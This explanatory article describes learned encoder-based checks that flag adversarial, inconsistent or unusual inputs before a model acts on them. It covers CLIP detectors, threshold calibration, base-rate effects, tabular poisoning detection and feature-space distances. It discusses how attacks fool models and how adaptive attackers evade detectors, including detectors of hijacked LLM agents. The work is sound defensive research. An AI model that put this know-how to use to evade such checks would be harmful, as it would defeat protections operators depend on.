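# Detecting manipulated or inconsistent inputs to machine learning systems with learned encoders

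## What a learned input check is and how it is judged

A learned input check examines an input, such as a photograph, a message or a sensor reading, before a machine learning model, called the protected model, acts on it. The check uses an encoder, a trained network that turns the input into a list of numbers representing what the input is about. It computes a score from those numbers and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The protected model, which might sort medical scans or steer a car, acts only on inputs that the check doesn't flag.

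Interest in such checks grew out of neural networks' weakness to "adversarial examples", a term Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined around 2014 for inputs altered so slightly that a person barely notices, yet enough to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on learned systems back to 2004, when researchers got past spam filters by editing the spam. Some defences try to make the model answer correctly even when the input has been altered. Others, which *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviews, try to spot altered inputs and reject them before they reach the model. The same methods can also look for inputs that are inconsistent without any attacker being involved.

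An attacker can often make a model give the wrong answer with high confidence, so the protected model's own confidence is a poor way to detect an attack. For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

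### From an image to a decision

A4D, a simple check described in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026), uses CLIP as its encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar outputs. A4D keeps CLIP frozen, meaning it does not change the trained weights.

An image arrives, and the encoder maps it to an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Single entries rarely have a readable meaning. What matters is the direction in which the whole vector points, and the usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

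$$\operatorname{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose embeddings had only three entries, with an image at u = (1, 2, 2) and a caption at v = (2, 1, 2). The products sum to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, both vectors have length 3, and the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A caption at (2, −2, 1) would give 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, which means no similarity to the image by this measure. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and doubling every entry of u would not change it because it does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

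A4D measures how similar the image's embedding is to the embeddings of ten short descriptions of damage, including "An image with noise" and "An image that contains tampering". To learn which of these ten similarities are normal, Krakover and colleagues run 200 clean images through the same steps, rescale each similarity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and find the weighted sum that varies most across the clean images (the first principal component). A new image's score is the sum of its rescaled similarities, using the same weights. The weights are calculated from clean images alone, so only an experiment can show whether attacks raise the score.

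A score decides nothing until someone sets a threshold. Operators do not know in advance which attacks they will face, so a common recipe uses acceptable inputs alone. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which introduces a check named SAEgis, gives it in its plainest form. Choose a tolerable share α of false alarms, score a set of clean images, and place the threshold τ so that a share α of them lies above it:

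$$\tau=\operatorname{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\{\,s(x): x \text{ clean}\,\}$$

SAEgis used an α of 2% and 100 clean images, so its threshold depends on only the two or three highest-scoring images. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) aimed for 0.1% false alarms and used 50,000 clean images. When they calibrated on 3,000 images instead, the false-alarm rate on test images ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% depending on the sample. With 20,000, it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%.

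A score above τ raises an alarm, and any other score sends the image on to the protected model. In a working system the check can also fail to run, and this case is easy to get wrong. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, describe their own system for recognising AI-generated images, in which every detector originally returned 0.0 when it could not read a file. Since 0.0 also meant "confidently real", these failures counted as evidence that the image was real. Recording them as missing data fixed this, but when four of five scores were missing and the remaining one pointed to "real", the system still gave a probability of 0.9985 that the image was AI-generated. They now recommend withholding a verdict unless detectors of at least two different designs have returned scores.

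### Why an encoder might notice what it never learned to look for

The oldest way to train an encoder is to teach a network to predict human-assigned image labels, then discard its last layer and keep the features beneath it. CLIP learns from captions, by pulling the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushing mismatched pairs apart. Other encoders need no human annotation. They learn by predicting a hidden part of an image or sentence, or the features of that part, from the rest. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image encoder trained without labels or captions, and reports that one frozen copy works for many different tasks and outperforms encoders trained with labels or accompanying text.

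None of this training teaches a network to recognise manipulation, but it may still help detect it. To predict a caption or a missing patch, a network has to learn a great deal about how the parts of a picture normally fit together, and a score computed from the network's output can use that information with little extra work. The CLIP results give this idea some support. Krakover and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings shift measurably under changes too small to see, although CLIP learned to match images with meanings.

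An encoder may also be poorly suited to detection, because training rewards it for discarding whatever does not help with its task, and that may include faint pixel noise. A more serious problem is that the sensitivity that makes an attack detectable also makes it work. Serban and colleagues give the example of an altered photograph of a car that still looks like the original but produces internal activity in the network close to the pattern for a dog. If its features exactly matched those of ordinary dog photographs, a check that used only those features would not detect it. Detection is possible only if the altered photograph differs in some respect from normal photographs of both cars and dogs.

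### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe a check at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{\text{bad inputs flagged}}{\text{all bad inputs}},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{\text{acceptable inputs flagged}}{\text{all acceptable inputs}}$$

Suppose two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.5, and four acceptable ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 flags one of the two bad inputs and one of the four acceptable ones, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 flags both bad inputs and keeps the FPR at 25%. Raising it to 0.8 instead reduces the FPR to 0% and keeps the TPR at 50%.

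The TPR depends on which inputs count as "bad". Wan and Yang attacked 5,000 images and counted only the 3,066 cases in which the attack turned a correct classification into a wrong one. That choice is sensible, but it means the TPR measures how often the check detects successful attacks, rather than attempted ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a check's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six inputs above form eight pairs of a bad and an acceptable input. The bad input scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

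Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on bad inputs and the accuracy on acceptable ones, and it depends on the threshold. Random guessing scores 50%. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 gives a balanced accuracy of (50% + 75%)/2 = 62.5%. Plain accuracy is misleading when bad inputs are rare. If one input in 10,000 is bad, a check that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

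AUROC is convenient for comparing checks but much less informative for running one, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate. Wan and Yang point out that under a strict limit on false alarms, the few acceptable images with the highest scores determine the threshold, so a check can separate typical images very well and still miss attacks at that threshold.

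### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are manipulated, and its check has a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 5%, for a balanced accuracy of 94%. The check flags 93 of the manipulated images and 49,995 (5%) of the other 999,900, so only about one in 540 flagged images is manipulated.

The share of alarms that are real is the precision. It depends on the two error rates and on the base rate π, the share of bad inputs in the stream:

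$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Improving the TPR barely helps. A check that caught all 100 manipulated images would add seven true alarms to the same 49,995 false ones. The FPR is what matters:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 93 | 1,000 | 8.5% |
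| 0.01% | 93 | 100 | 48% |

Researchers in computer security faced this problem long before learned encoders. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which are traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every trace would need an FPR of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he judged that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

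Test sets contain far too many attacks, so they overstate how precise a detector would be in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that flag AI agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. When they assumed a more plausible 2%, a detector of their own with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

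The best recent FPRs for image checks are far below 5%. VoteAlign, a check built on several layers of CLIP, flagged 99.97% of successful attacks and 27 of 100,000 normal images, but the attackers in that test did not try to evade it. In the million-image example, those rates would give about 100 true alarms and 270 false ones. An operator could work with that, even though nearly three in four alarms would be false.

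The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the operator responds to them. Rejecting every flagged input is simple and keeps the protected model safe, but at an FPR of 5% it turns away one legitimate user in twenty. Sending flagged inputs to a person is less harsh on those users but takes much more time. At a minute each, the 50,000 alarms above would take more than 800 hours. Some systems can fall back on another source, such as a vehicle that ignores a suspect camera frame and relies on radar. This works only if the other source is sound and the alarm comes before the model has acted. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) adds the option of asking for verification, and notes that more false alarms can be justified for a callback before a large payment than for blocking routine calls. It also suggests limiting checks to such high-value moments, where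 attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. This raises precision without any change to the detector.

### The argument in four premises

The case for learned input checks rests on four claims, and a check that is to work against attackers in daily use needs all of them:

1. Bad inputs leave a trace in the learned features.
2. Acceptable inputs do not show the same trace.
3. An attacker cannot remove the trace without losing the effect of the attack.
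4. A threshold set on old data works on new data.

There is good evidence that bad inputs leave some trace, though its strength varies a great deal. Krakover and colleagues found that attacks push CLIP embeddings in a common direction, and that stronger attacks push them further. A crude check that measured only how far an image's embedding had moved in that direction reached an AUROC of 0.94 against a one-step attack of fixed strength, but only 0.66 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Detection also depends on what is measured. SAEgis adds a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a sparse set of features, and counts how many attack-related features an image activates. This count helped distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but the network's error in reconstructing the activity hardly differed between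 the two.

At an FPR of 5%, the claim about acceptable inputs holds for 95% of them, which the million-image example shows is of little help. The exceptions are unlikely to be random. A grainy night photograph, for example, could well resemble "An image with noise" even if nobody has tampered with it. In the agent study, Abbasi and colleagues kept the attacks the same and varied only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

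Ordinary test sets cannot show whether an attacker can remove the trace. Testing this requires an informed attacker, one who knows the check and tries to fool both it and the protected model. VoteAlign's 99.97% does not measure this, because the attacks behind it targeted only the classifier. The omission is common, as only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt to the detector.

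The last premise fails measurably. The quantile recipe gives the intended false-alarm rate only if new acceptable inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls*, a simpler alternative to SAEgis had near-perfect precision on the kind of images used to build it and about 70% on other kinds, even though half of the test images were attacked. Wan and Yang applied thresholds set on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, to satellite images, with a target FPR of 0.5%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on 2,000 clean satellite images. GeoLID, an older type of check based on the local geometry of the features, flagged 57% of them. Resetting GeoLID's threshold on satellite images cut its false-alarm rate to 0.2% but also reduced its detection rate from 84% to 29%.

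## Inconsistent, manipulated and unusual inputs

The phrase "bad inputs" in the four premises covers three properties. Parts of an input may contradict each other, somebody may have altered it to cause an error, or it may resemble nothing in the model's training data. A check that detects one of these well can be useless for the others, and inputs unlike the training data are often acceptable.

### Three definitions

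Semantic inconsistency is a relation that fails to hold. Take an input with parts x₁ to xₖ and a context c, and let R be a relation that is true of every combination that can occur together. The input is inconsistent when

$$R(x_1,\dots,x_k;\,c)=\text{false}$$

The parts of an input might be the fields of a form, a picture and its caption, or readings from two sensors. Its context might be a date, a place or an earlier message. "Nine years old" and "married" are both ordinary entries, and they conflict only when they describe the same person.

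The definition does not specify a cause. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys wireless systems that transmit meaning instead of exact symbols. It lists attacks, corrupted training data and mismatched shared knowledge among the causes of failures of meaning, which can occur even when every symbol arrives intact. Likewise, an instruction missing the word "not" conflicts with what its sender meant, whether an attacker removed the word or a careless typist left it out.

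Some relations are strict rules, such as that a total must equal the sum of its items. But most relations an encoder learns are only regularities in data, which do not distinguish impossible cases from rare ones.

Adversarial manipulation is a change that someone chose in order to make a model err. Since a purpose is hard to measure, researchers usually work with a formula instead. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write f for the model and O for an "oracle" that always returns the true label, which in practice means a group of people. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* created so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Applying this takes a human verdict on every candidate, so most research limits the attacker to small changes to an input x that the model classifies correctly:

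$$f(x^*)\neq f(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

An altered version of an input x is an adversarial perturbation of x if the prediction changes and the size of the alteration stays within a budget ε. This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't affect the true label. Measures of size include the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ₀ norm, which is the number of pixels changed. If a three-pixel image goes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.8), its ℓ∞ change is 0.1 and its ℓ₀ change is 2.

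The formula and the definition do not fully match. Random sensor noise that changes a prediction satisfies the formula without an attacker, while a failed attack does not satisfy it even though someone tampered with the input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) adds the condition that an adversary created the input. That restores the purpose, but the condition concerns the input's history, so examining the input can at best provide evidence that it holds.

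Being out of distribution is a matter of probability. Let p be the density of the training data, which is high where examples cluster and low where there are few. An input is out of distribution when

$$p(x)<\delta$$

for some small δ that somebody has to choose. The property is relative to the training data, so a chest X-ray is out of distribution for a model trained on street scenes and routine for one trained in a hospital. It also has no bearing on whether the input is valid. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, people agree on the label of many inputs that would never appear in a training set, partly because those who compile such sets clean them up. The digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, are all centred and straightened. A badly slanted 7 is unusual by that standard and is still a 7.

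### Why none of the three implies another

A clerk who enters a married person's age as 9 instead of 39 creates an inconsistent record without manipulating anything. Inconsistent records can also be in distribution. If a form has "married" as its default and clerks often forget to change it, the training data will contain thousands of records that list children as married, and another such record will look typical.

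A manipulated input can be consistent, since an attacker who can forge the readings of two sensors can make them agree. It can also look like ordinary data. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace an image of an 8 with any unaltered digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8. The replacement comes from the same distribution as the other test images. An unusual input may be neither inconsistent nor manipulated, as when a street camera films a city's first snowfall.

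The table below applies the definitions to six cases.

| Input | Inconsistent? | Manipulated? | Out of distribution? | Information that would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with invisible adversarial noise | No | Yes | Not in what it shows, but often in its fine detail | The fine detail, or the original file |
| True photograph under the wrong caption | Yes | Only if someone chose the caption to fool a model | Usually not | The match between picture and caption, or the photograph's place and date |
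| Record of a nine-year-old listed as married | Yes | Only if someone falsified it to fool a model | Yes as a combination, unless the error is common | The usual link between age and marital status |
| Camera and laser scanner both reporting the same forged object | No | Yes | Not necessarily | A source that the attacker did not control |
| Genuine but rare event | No | No | Yes | Independent confirmation of the event |
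| Legitimate document on an obscure subject | No | No | Yes | Knowledge of the subject |

The cases in the last three rows cannot be decided from the input alone. A better encoder would not help, because two inputs with the same contents can differ in whether they are true. The last two rows also keep causing false alarms in any check that treats improbability as a sign of tampering.

The "No" for the noisy photograph depends on what counts as a part. The parts of the picture appear consistent to a person. If the features that different layers of a network compute from the picture also count as parts, they may well conflict, and a check can use that conflict.

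### Sensitivity and invariance

An encoder that responded only to meaning would give the same embedding to any two pictures with the same content. It would be excellent for comparing a photograph with a caption but useless for detecting invisible noise. If noise changes an image x into x* without changing its meaning, then E(x*) = E(x). Any score s calculated from the embedding is then the same for both images, so a check based on that score must flag both or pass both.

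Now replace it with an encoder that does respond to fine detail. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file alters fine detail too, in ways that nobody notices, and so does resizing it. The embedding moves in these cases as well, and the check may start to flag ordinary holiday pictures. Premise by premise, the dilemma runs as follows:

1. An invisible perturbation does not change what an image means.
2. An encoder that responds only to meaning gives the original and the perturbed image the same embedding, so no score based on it can separate them.
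3. An encoder that reveals the perturbation must therefore respond to something other than meaning.
4. Harmless processing, such as compression, changes the same kind of detail.
5. A check that catches the perturbation will therefore flag harmless processing too.

The first four steps of the argument are sound, but the fifth does not follow, because an encoder can respond to both kinds of change but respond differently to each. Suppose two entries of an embedding track fine detail and are both zero for a clean photograph. If compression moves them to (2, 0) and an attack moves them to (0, 2), a threshold on the total distance moved flags both images, whereas a threshold on the second entry flags only the attacked one. Experiments must test whether real encoders separate the two this clearly, for each encoder and each kind of processing.

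The thought experiment also leaves out the protected model. The attack succeeds because this model is sensitive to the noise, so at least this model always has features that respond to a successful attack.

Real networks are far from the ideal of responding only to meaning. They react to changes that do not matter and fail to react to many that do. Jacobsen and colleagues call the second failure excessive invariance. To demonstrate it, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as its input and preserves all the information, but the classifier uses only the first 1,000 numbers to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 class numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to find the image that would produce this combination.

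The resulting pictures looked like the image that had supplied the ignored numbers, but the network gave each of them exactly the same probabilities, over all 1,000 classes, as the image that had supplied the class numbers. The network was a competent classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18, a widely used network of the time. A search by gradient descent produced the same failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, although the outputs matched only approximately. An input check that used only these final outputs would not detect that an image's entire visible content had been replaced.

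Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label but not for extracting more. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that gave away the digit. A standard network learned the training set without error, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test images when the pixel was removed, although the digits were intact. Their remedy adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and penalises the main network when this classifier succeeds. In the reversible network, this cut the test error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

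Another way to approach the meaning-only ideal is to train a model to ignore all small changes, but distance in pixels is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, whereas moving the 3 slightly to one side can change more pixels and leave it a 3. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true label. A model trained to ignore changes only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify a shifted 3, because the shift is a larger change. If the model is trained to ignore larger changes, it will still label the image a 3 after it has become a 5. A better measure of distance would remove this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, since each image could then be labelled correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

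The effect is large in practice. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes in what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked a model whose prediction, for 87% of MNIST test images, is correct and provably stays the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results along with unmodified images. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The model's prediction matched the human label on only 12% of them, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same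 prediction even when an edit had changed the digit.

None of this rules out a check based on learned features. Tramèr and colleagues studied final classifications and state that their result implies nothing about a model's feature layers. They also cite contrary evidence that robustly trained networks were less likely than ordinary ones to give similar internal representations to images with different meanings.

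Another reply to the dilemma is that a check can use more than one embedding. It can combine an encoder that mostly tracks meaning with another that keeps fine detail, or read several layers of the same network. The combination is itself an encoder that responds to detail, so it still has to distinguish attacks from compression, but the check can now test whether the embeddings agree. In a compressed photograph of a car, the early layers change a little and the late layers still indicate a car. In an attacked photograph, the early layers may still fit a car while the late layers indicate a dog. This disagreement is an inconsistency in the sense defined above, and compression alone should rarely produce it. This is a good answer to the dilemma as stated, but it assumes that the attacker does not also try to keep the layers in agreement.

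### Broken patterns in tables

Inconsistency is easier to study in tables than in images because the parts of an input are its fields. *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) describes an early check for such inconsistency. Its encoder, PicketNet, is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. During training, each field of a row is hidden in turn, and the network predicts it from the others. For a number, the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a category or a short text, the network assigns probabilities to a small set of alternatives that includes the true value, and the error is larger when the true value gets a lower probability.

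For the married nine-year-old, the model should predict "single" when the marital status is hidden and an adult's age when the age is hidden. Both fields then have large errors, which show that the entries conflict but not which one is wrong.

Some fields are harder to predict than others, so Picket divides each field's error by the median error for that field in the whole table D, and adds up the results over all T fields:

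$$\text{Loss}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\text{Loss}_i(x)}{\operatorname{median}_D(\text{Loss}_i)}$$

A row with three fields and typical errors scores 3. If the error in one field rises to ten times the median, the row scores 12.

PicketNet learns from the same table it is meant to clean, on the assumption that fewer than half of the rows are corrupt. It goes through the table 50 times, records the errors during the next 20 passes, discards suspicious rows and continues training on the rest. Filtering this early worked better than filtering after training, because a network trained for long enough also learns to reproduce the corrupt rows.

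Picket discards rows with unusually low scores as well as those with unusually high ones. Accidental errors break the pattern in the data and raise a row's score. Poisoned rows, which an attacker plants in training data to spoil the model trained on it, had low scores instead. According to Liu and colleagues, poisoned rows have to sit close together in a few places to be effective, so the network learns them quickly. Both kinds of bad row left a trace, as the first premise requires, but a check with only an upper threshold, like the quantile recipe for images, would have rated the poisoned rows as exceptionally trustworthy.

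The main experiments used six tables of between 891 and 32,561 rows, covering wines, census records, household income, restaurants, Titanic passengers and candidate pulsars. With 20% of the rows corrupted, Picket was the only method whose AUROC stayed close to or above 0.8 on every table, whether the corruption was random errors, systematic errors or poisoning. Three rival methods matched it in some settings and did badly in others. Removing the flagged rows also repaired most of the damage from poisoning. A simple classifier of wine quality was 75.5% accurate when trained on clean data, 68.5% when trained on poisoned data and 75.0% after filtering. On artificial tables, Picket improved as the fields became more dependent on one another, while its rivals did not, which is good evidence that it uses those dependencies.

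Picket can also screen new rows before a protected model acts on them. Here it looks only for "victims", rows that the model gets wrong but would have classified correctly without the corruption. For each of the model's classes, Liu and colleagues trained a small detector on artificially corrupted rows, using both the original fields and the prediction error for each field. They measured the detectors' performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. When half of the rows are victims, as in the detectors' training data, flagging every row gives an F1 of 0.67.

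The benefit of the learned dependencies depends heavily on the kind of corruption. For typing errors, missing values and wrong units in the Titanic table, adding the prediction errors raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.89 with one of the protected models. Against adversarial perturbations, the gain over using the original fields alone was only 0.003 to 0.034, even though the attackers targeted only the protected model and not the check. The summed score alone had an F1 of 0.66 to 0.74 across nine tests, little better than flagging every row. A row can break a pattern in a field that doesn't affect the prediction, and an adversarial change can flip the prediction while hardly disturbing the pattern.

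Nearly all of the corruption in these experiments was artificial. The exception was Food, a table of 3,000 rows, 30.3% of which contained real errors, and every method performed poorly on it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the errors being slight, and note that the errors did little harm to the models trained on the table. The AUROC of 0.8 describes performance on artificial errors, so it may not carry over to real ones.

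The other problem is that filtering can remove more of the correct rows from small groups. Liu and colleagues compared the share of uncorrupted rows that survived filtering for people with common and rare values of an attribute. In the household income survey, the share for people with less common languages was 37 percentage points lower when the injected errors were random and 48 points lower when they were systematic. Most other attributes showed much smaller gaps. Still, the second premise, that acceptable inputs do not show the trace, failed for an identifiable group of people with correct records.

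Later work has kept the idea and changed the machinery. *Picket* had to train a new network for every table, whereas Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, use a frozen network called TabPFN, which learned from a large collection of synthetic tables and predicts a missing value from example rows without further training. A small encoder, trained for each table on normal rows only, first turns a row into a vector z with p entries. TabPFN then predicts each entry from the others, with up to 500 normal rows as examples. The score compares each miss with the variation that is normal at that point:

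$$s(x)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{(z_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2}$$

Here μ̂ⱼ is the predicted value and σ̂ⱼ is the expected spread around it. An error of 1 where the spread is 0.5 adds 4 to the sum, while an error of 2 where the spread is 2 adds only 1. This corrects a weakness in Picket's scaling, which uses the same median for a field in every row, even if the field varies more in some kinds of row than in others.

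Lu and colleagues compared the method with 26 others on 57 tables. It had the highest average AUROC (0.740) on tables with more than 100 fields, but ranked seventh on those with 20 or fewer, scoring 0.855 against the best method's 0.901. Dependencies seem to matter most when there are many of them, and simple distance measures are hard to beat on small tables. *LLM as Detector* (2026) applies a language model to the same problem and is also based on the view that anomalies in tables often arise from broken dependencies rather than single extreme values.

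Distance sometimes fails to reveal anomalies, as it does in a small table called Wilt. The table describes trees in satellite images by five measurements, and the anomalies are 257 diseased trees among 4,562 normal entries. The diseased trees are scattered among the normal ones, so most rival methods had an AUROC below 0.75. Lu and colleagues reached 0.975 by testing how the measurements fit together. Without the learned encoder, the same approach fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. However, the diseased trees were real, and nothing in the table suggests that their measurements were wrong. They stood out because they broke a learned relation between the measurements, and false numbers that broke it in the same way would have produced the same score.

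## Distance from normal data in feature space

The oldest learned checks compare a new input's embedding with those of clean inputs and flag it if it is too far away. They work in feature space because a successful attack must change the protected model's features, however little it changes the pixels. The diseased trees in the Wilt table were hard to find by distance because they lay among the normal ones. For images, too, distance helps only if the encoder places bad inputs away from acceptable ones.

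### Four measures of distance

Nearest-neighbour distance is the simplest. An operator stores the embeddings of some clean inputs as a reference set. For a new embedding z, the check measures the distance to every stored embedding, sorts the results so that r₁ is the smallest, and averages the first k:

$$s_{k\text{-NN}}(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j(z)$$

Kernel density estimation uses the whole reference set. It centres a smooth bump K on each of the n reference embeddings and averages their heights at z:

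$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_h(z-z_j)$$

An input is flagged if the density of reference embeddings around it is low. Each reference embedding usually contributes a Gaussian bump to the density, whose height falls with distance d in proportion to exp(−d²/2h²), where h is the bandwidth. If h is 1, a reference embedding at distance 1 contributes 61% of the maximum height and one at distance 3 contributes 1%. The right bandwidth varies a lot between datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

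Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the features vary together. From the clean embeddings, the check computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance of a new embedding is

$$d^2(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Suppose there are two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Then

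$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

$$d^2(2,2)=\frac{4+4-7.2}{0.19}\approx 4.2,\qquad d^2(2,-2)=\frac{4+4+7.2}{0.19}=80$$

In clean data the two features nearly always rise and fall together. The point (2, −2) breaks that pattern, though neither value is especially rare by itself. The record of the married nine-year-old has the same kind of conflict.

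In practice, Σ often has no inverse, for example because one feature is always twice another. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions in which the reference data never vary. A departure in one of those directions then adds nothing to the score, although it should be highly suspicious.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of m dimensions, multiplying a ball's radius by some factor multiplies its volume by that factor to the power m. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ball by 8, so the dimension can be worked out from the growth:

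$$m=\frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

LID applies this idea around a single point, with the share of data within a given radius in place of volume. The usual estimate needs only the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(z)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of 1.7, while four at distances 2, 2, 3 and 3 give 4.9, although the average distance is 2.5 in both cases. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal and an adversarial point had the same average neighbour distance and the same kernel density, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

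Attacks are expected to raise local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because normal data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker can alter every pixel and so push an image off that surface in many directions. The image's neighbours then come from several parts of the data and together span more dimensions.

### Results on image classifiers

Ma and colleagues computed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of a classifier, using 100 clean images as the reference set and the nearest 20 or 30 as neighbours. They trained a logistic regression to combine the layers' LID values. The training data included images with random noise, labelled as acceptable, so that the detector would not flag noise in general. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.989, compared with 0.914 for kernel density. Against a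 one-step attack, the figures were 0.824 and 0.649.

A few months later, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, adapted Mahalanobis distance to classifiers. They calculated a separate mean for each class c and one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an image by its distance from the nearest class:

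$$s(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here f(x) is the feature vector at one layer. Two additions improved the score. The check first changes the image slightly to reduce its distance from the nearest class, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It then combines the distances from several layers, using weights that a logistic regression learns from examples of good and bad inputs.

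These additions account for much of the method's success. Lee and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to detect photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. At an FPR of 5%, the plain distance flagged 54.5% of them and the full method flagged 96.4%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same network, the full method had an AUROC of 0.958 and LID had 0.822. LID had achieved 0.989 in its original test on CIFAR-10, so the network and attack settings affect these figures at least as much as the choice of measure.

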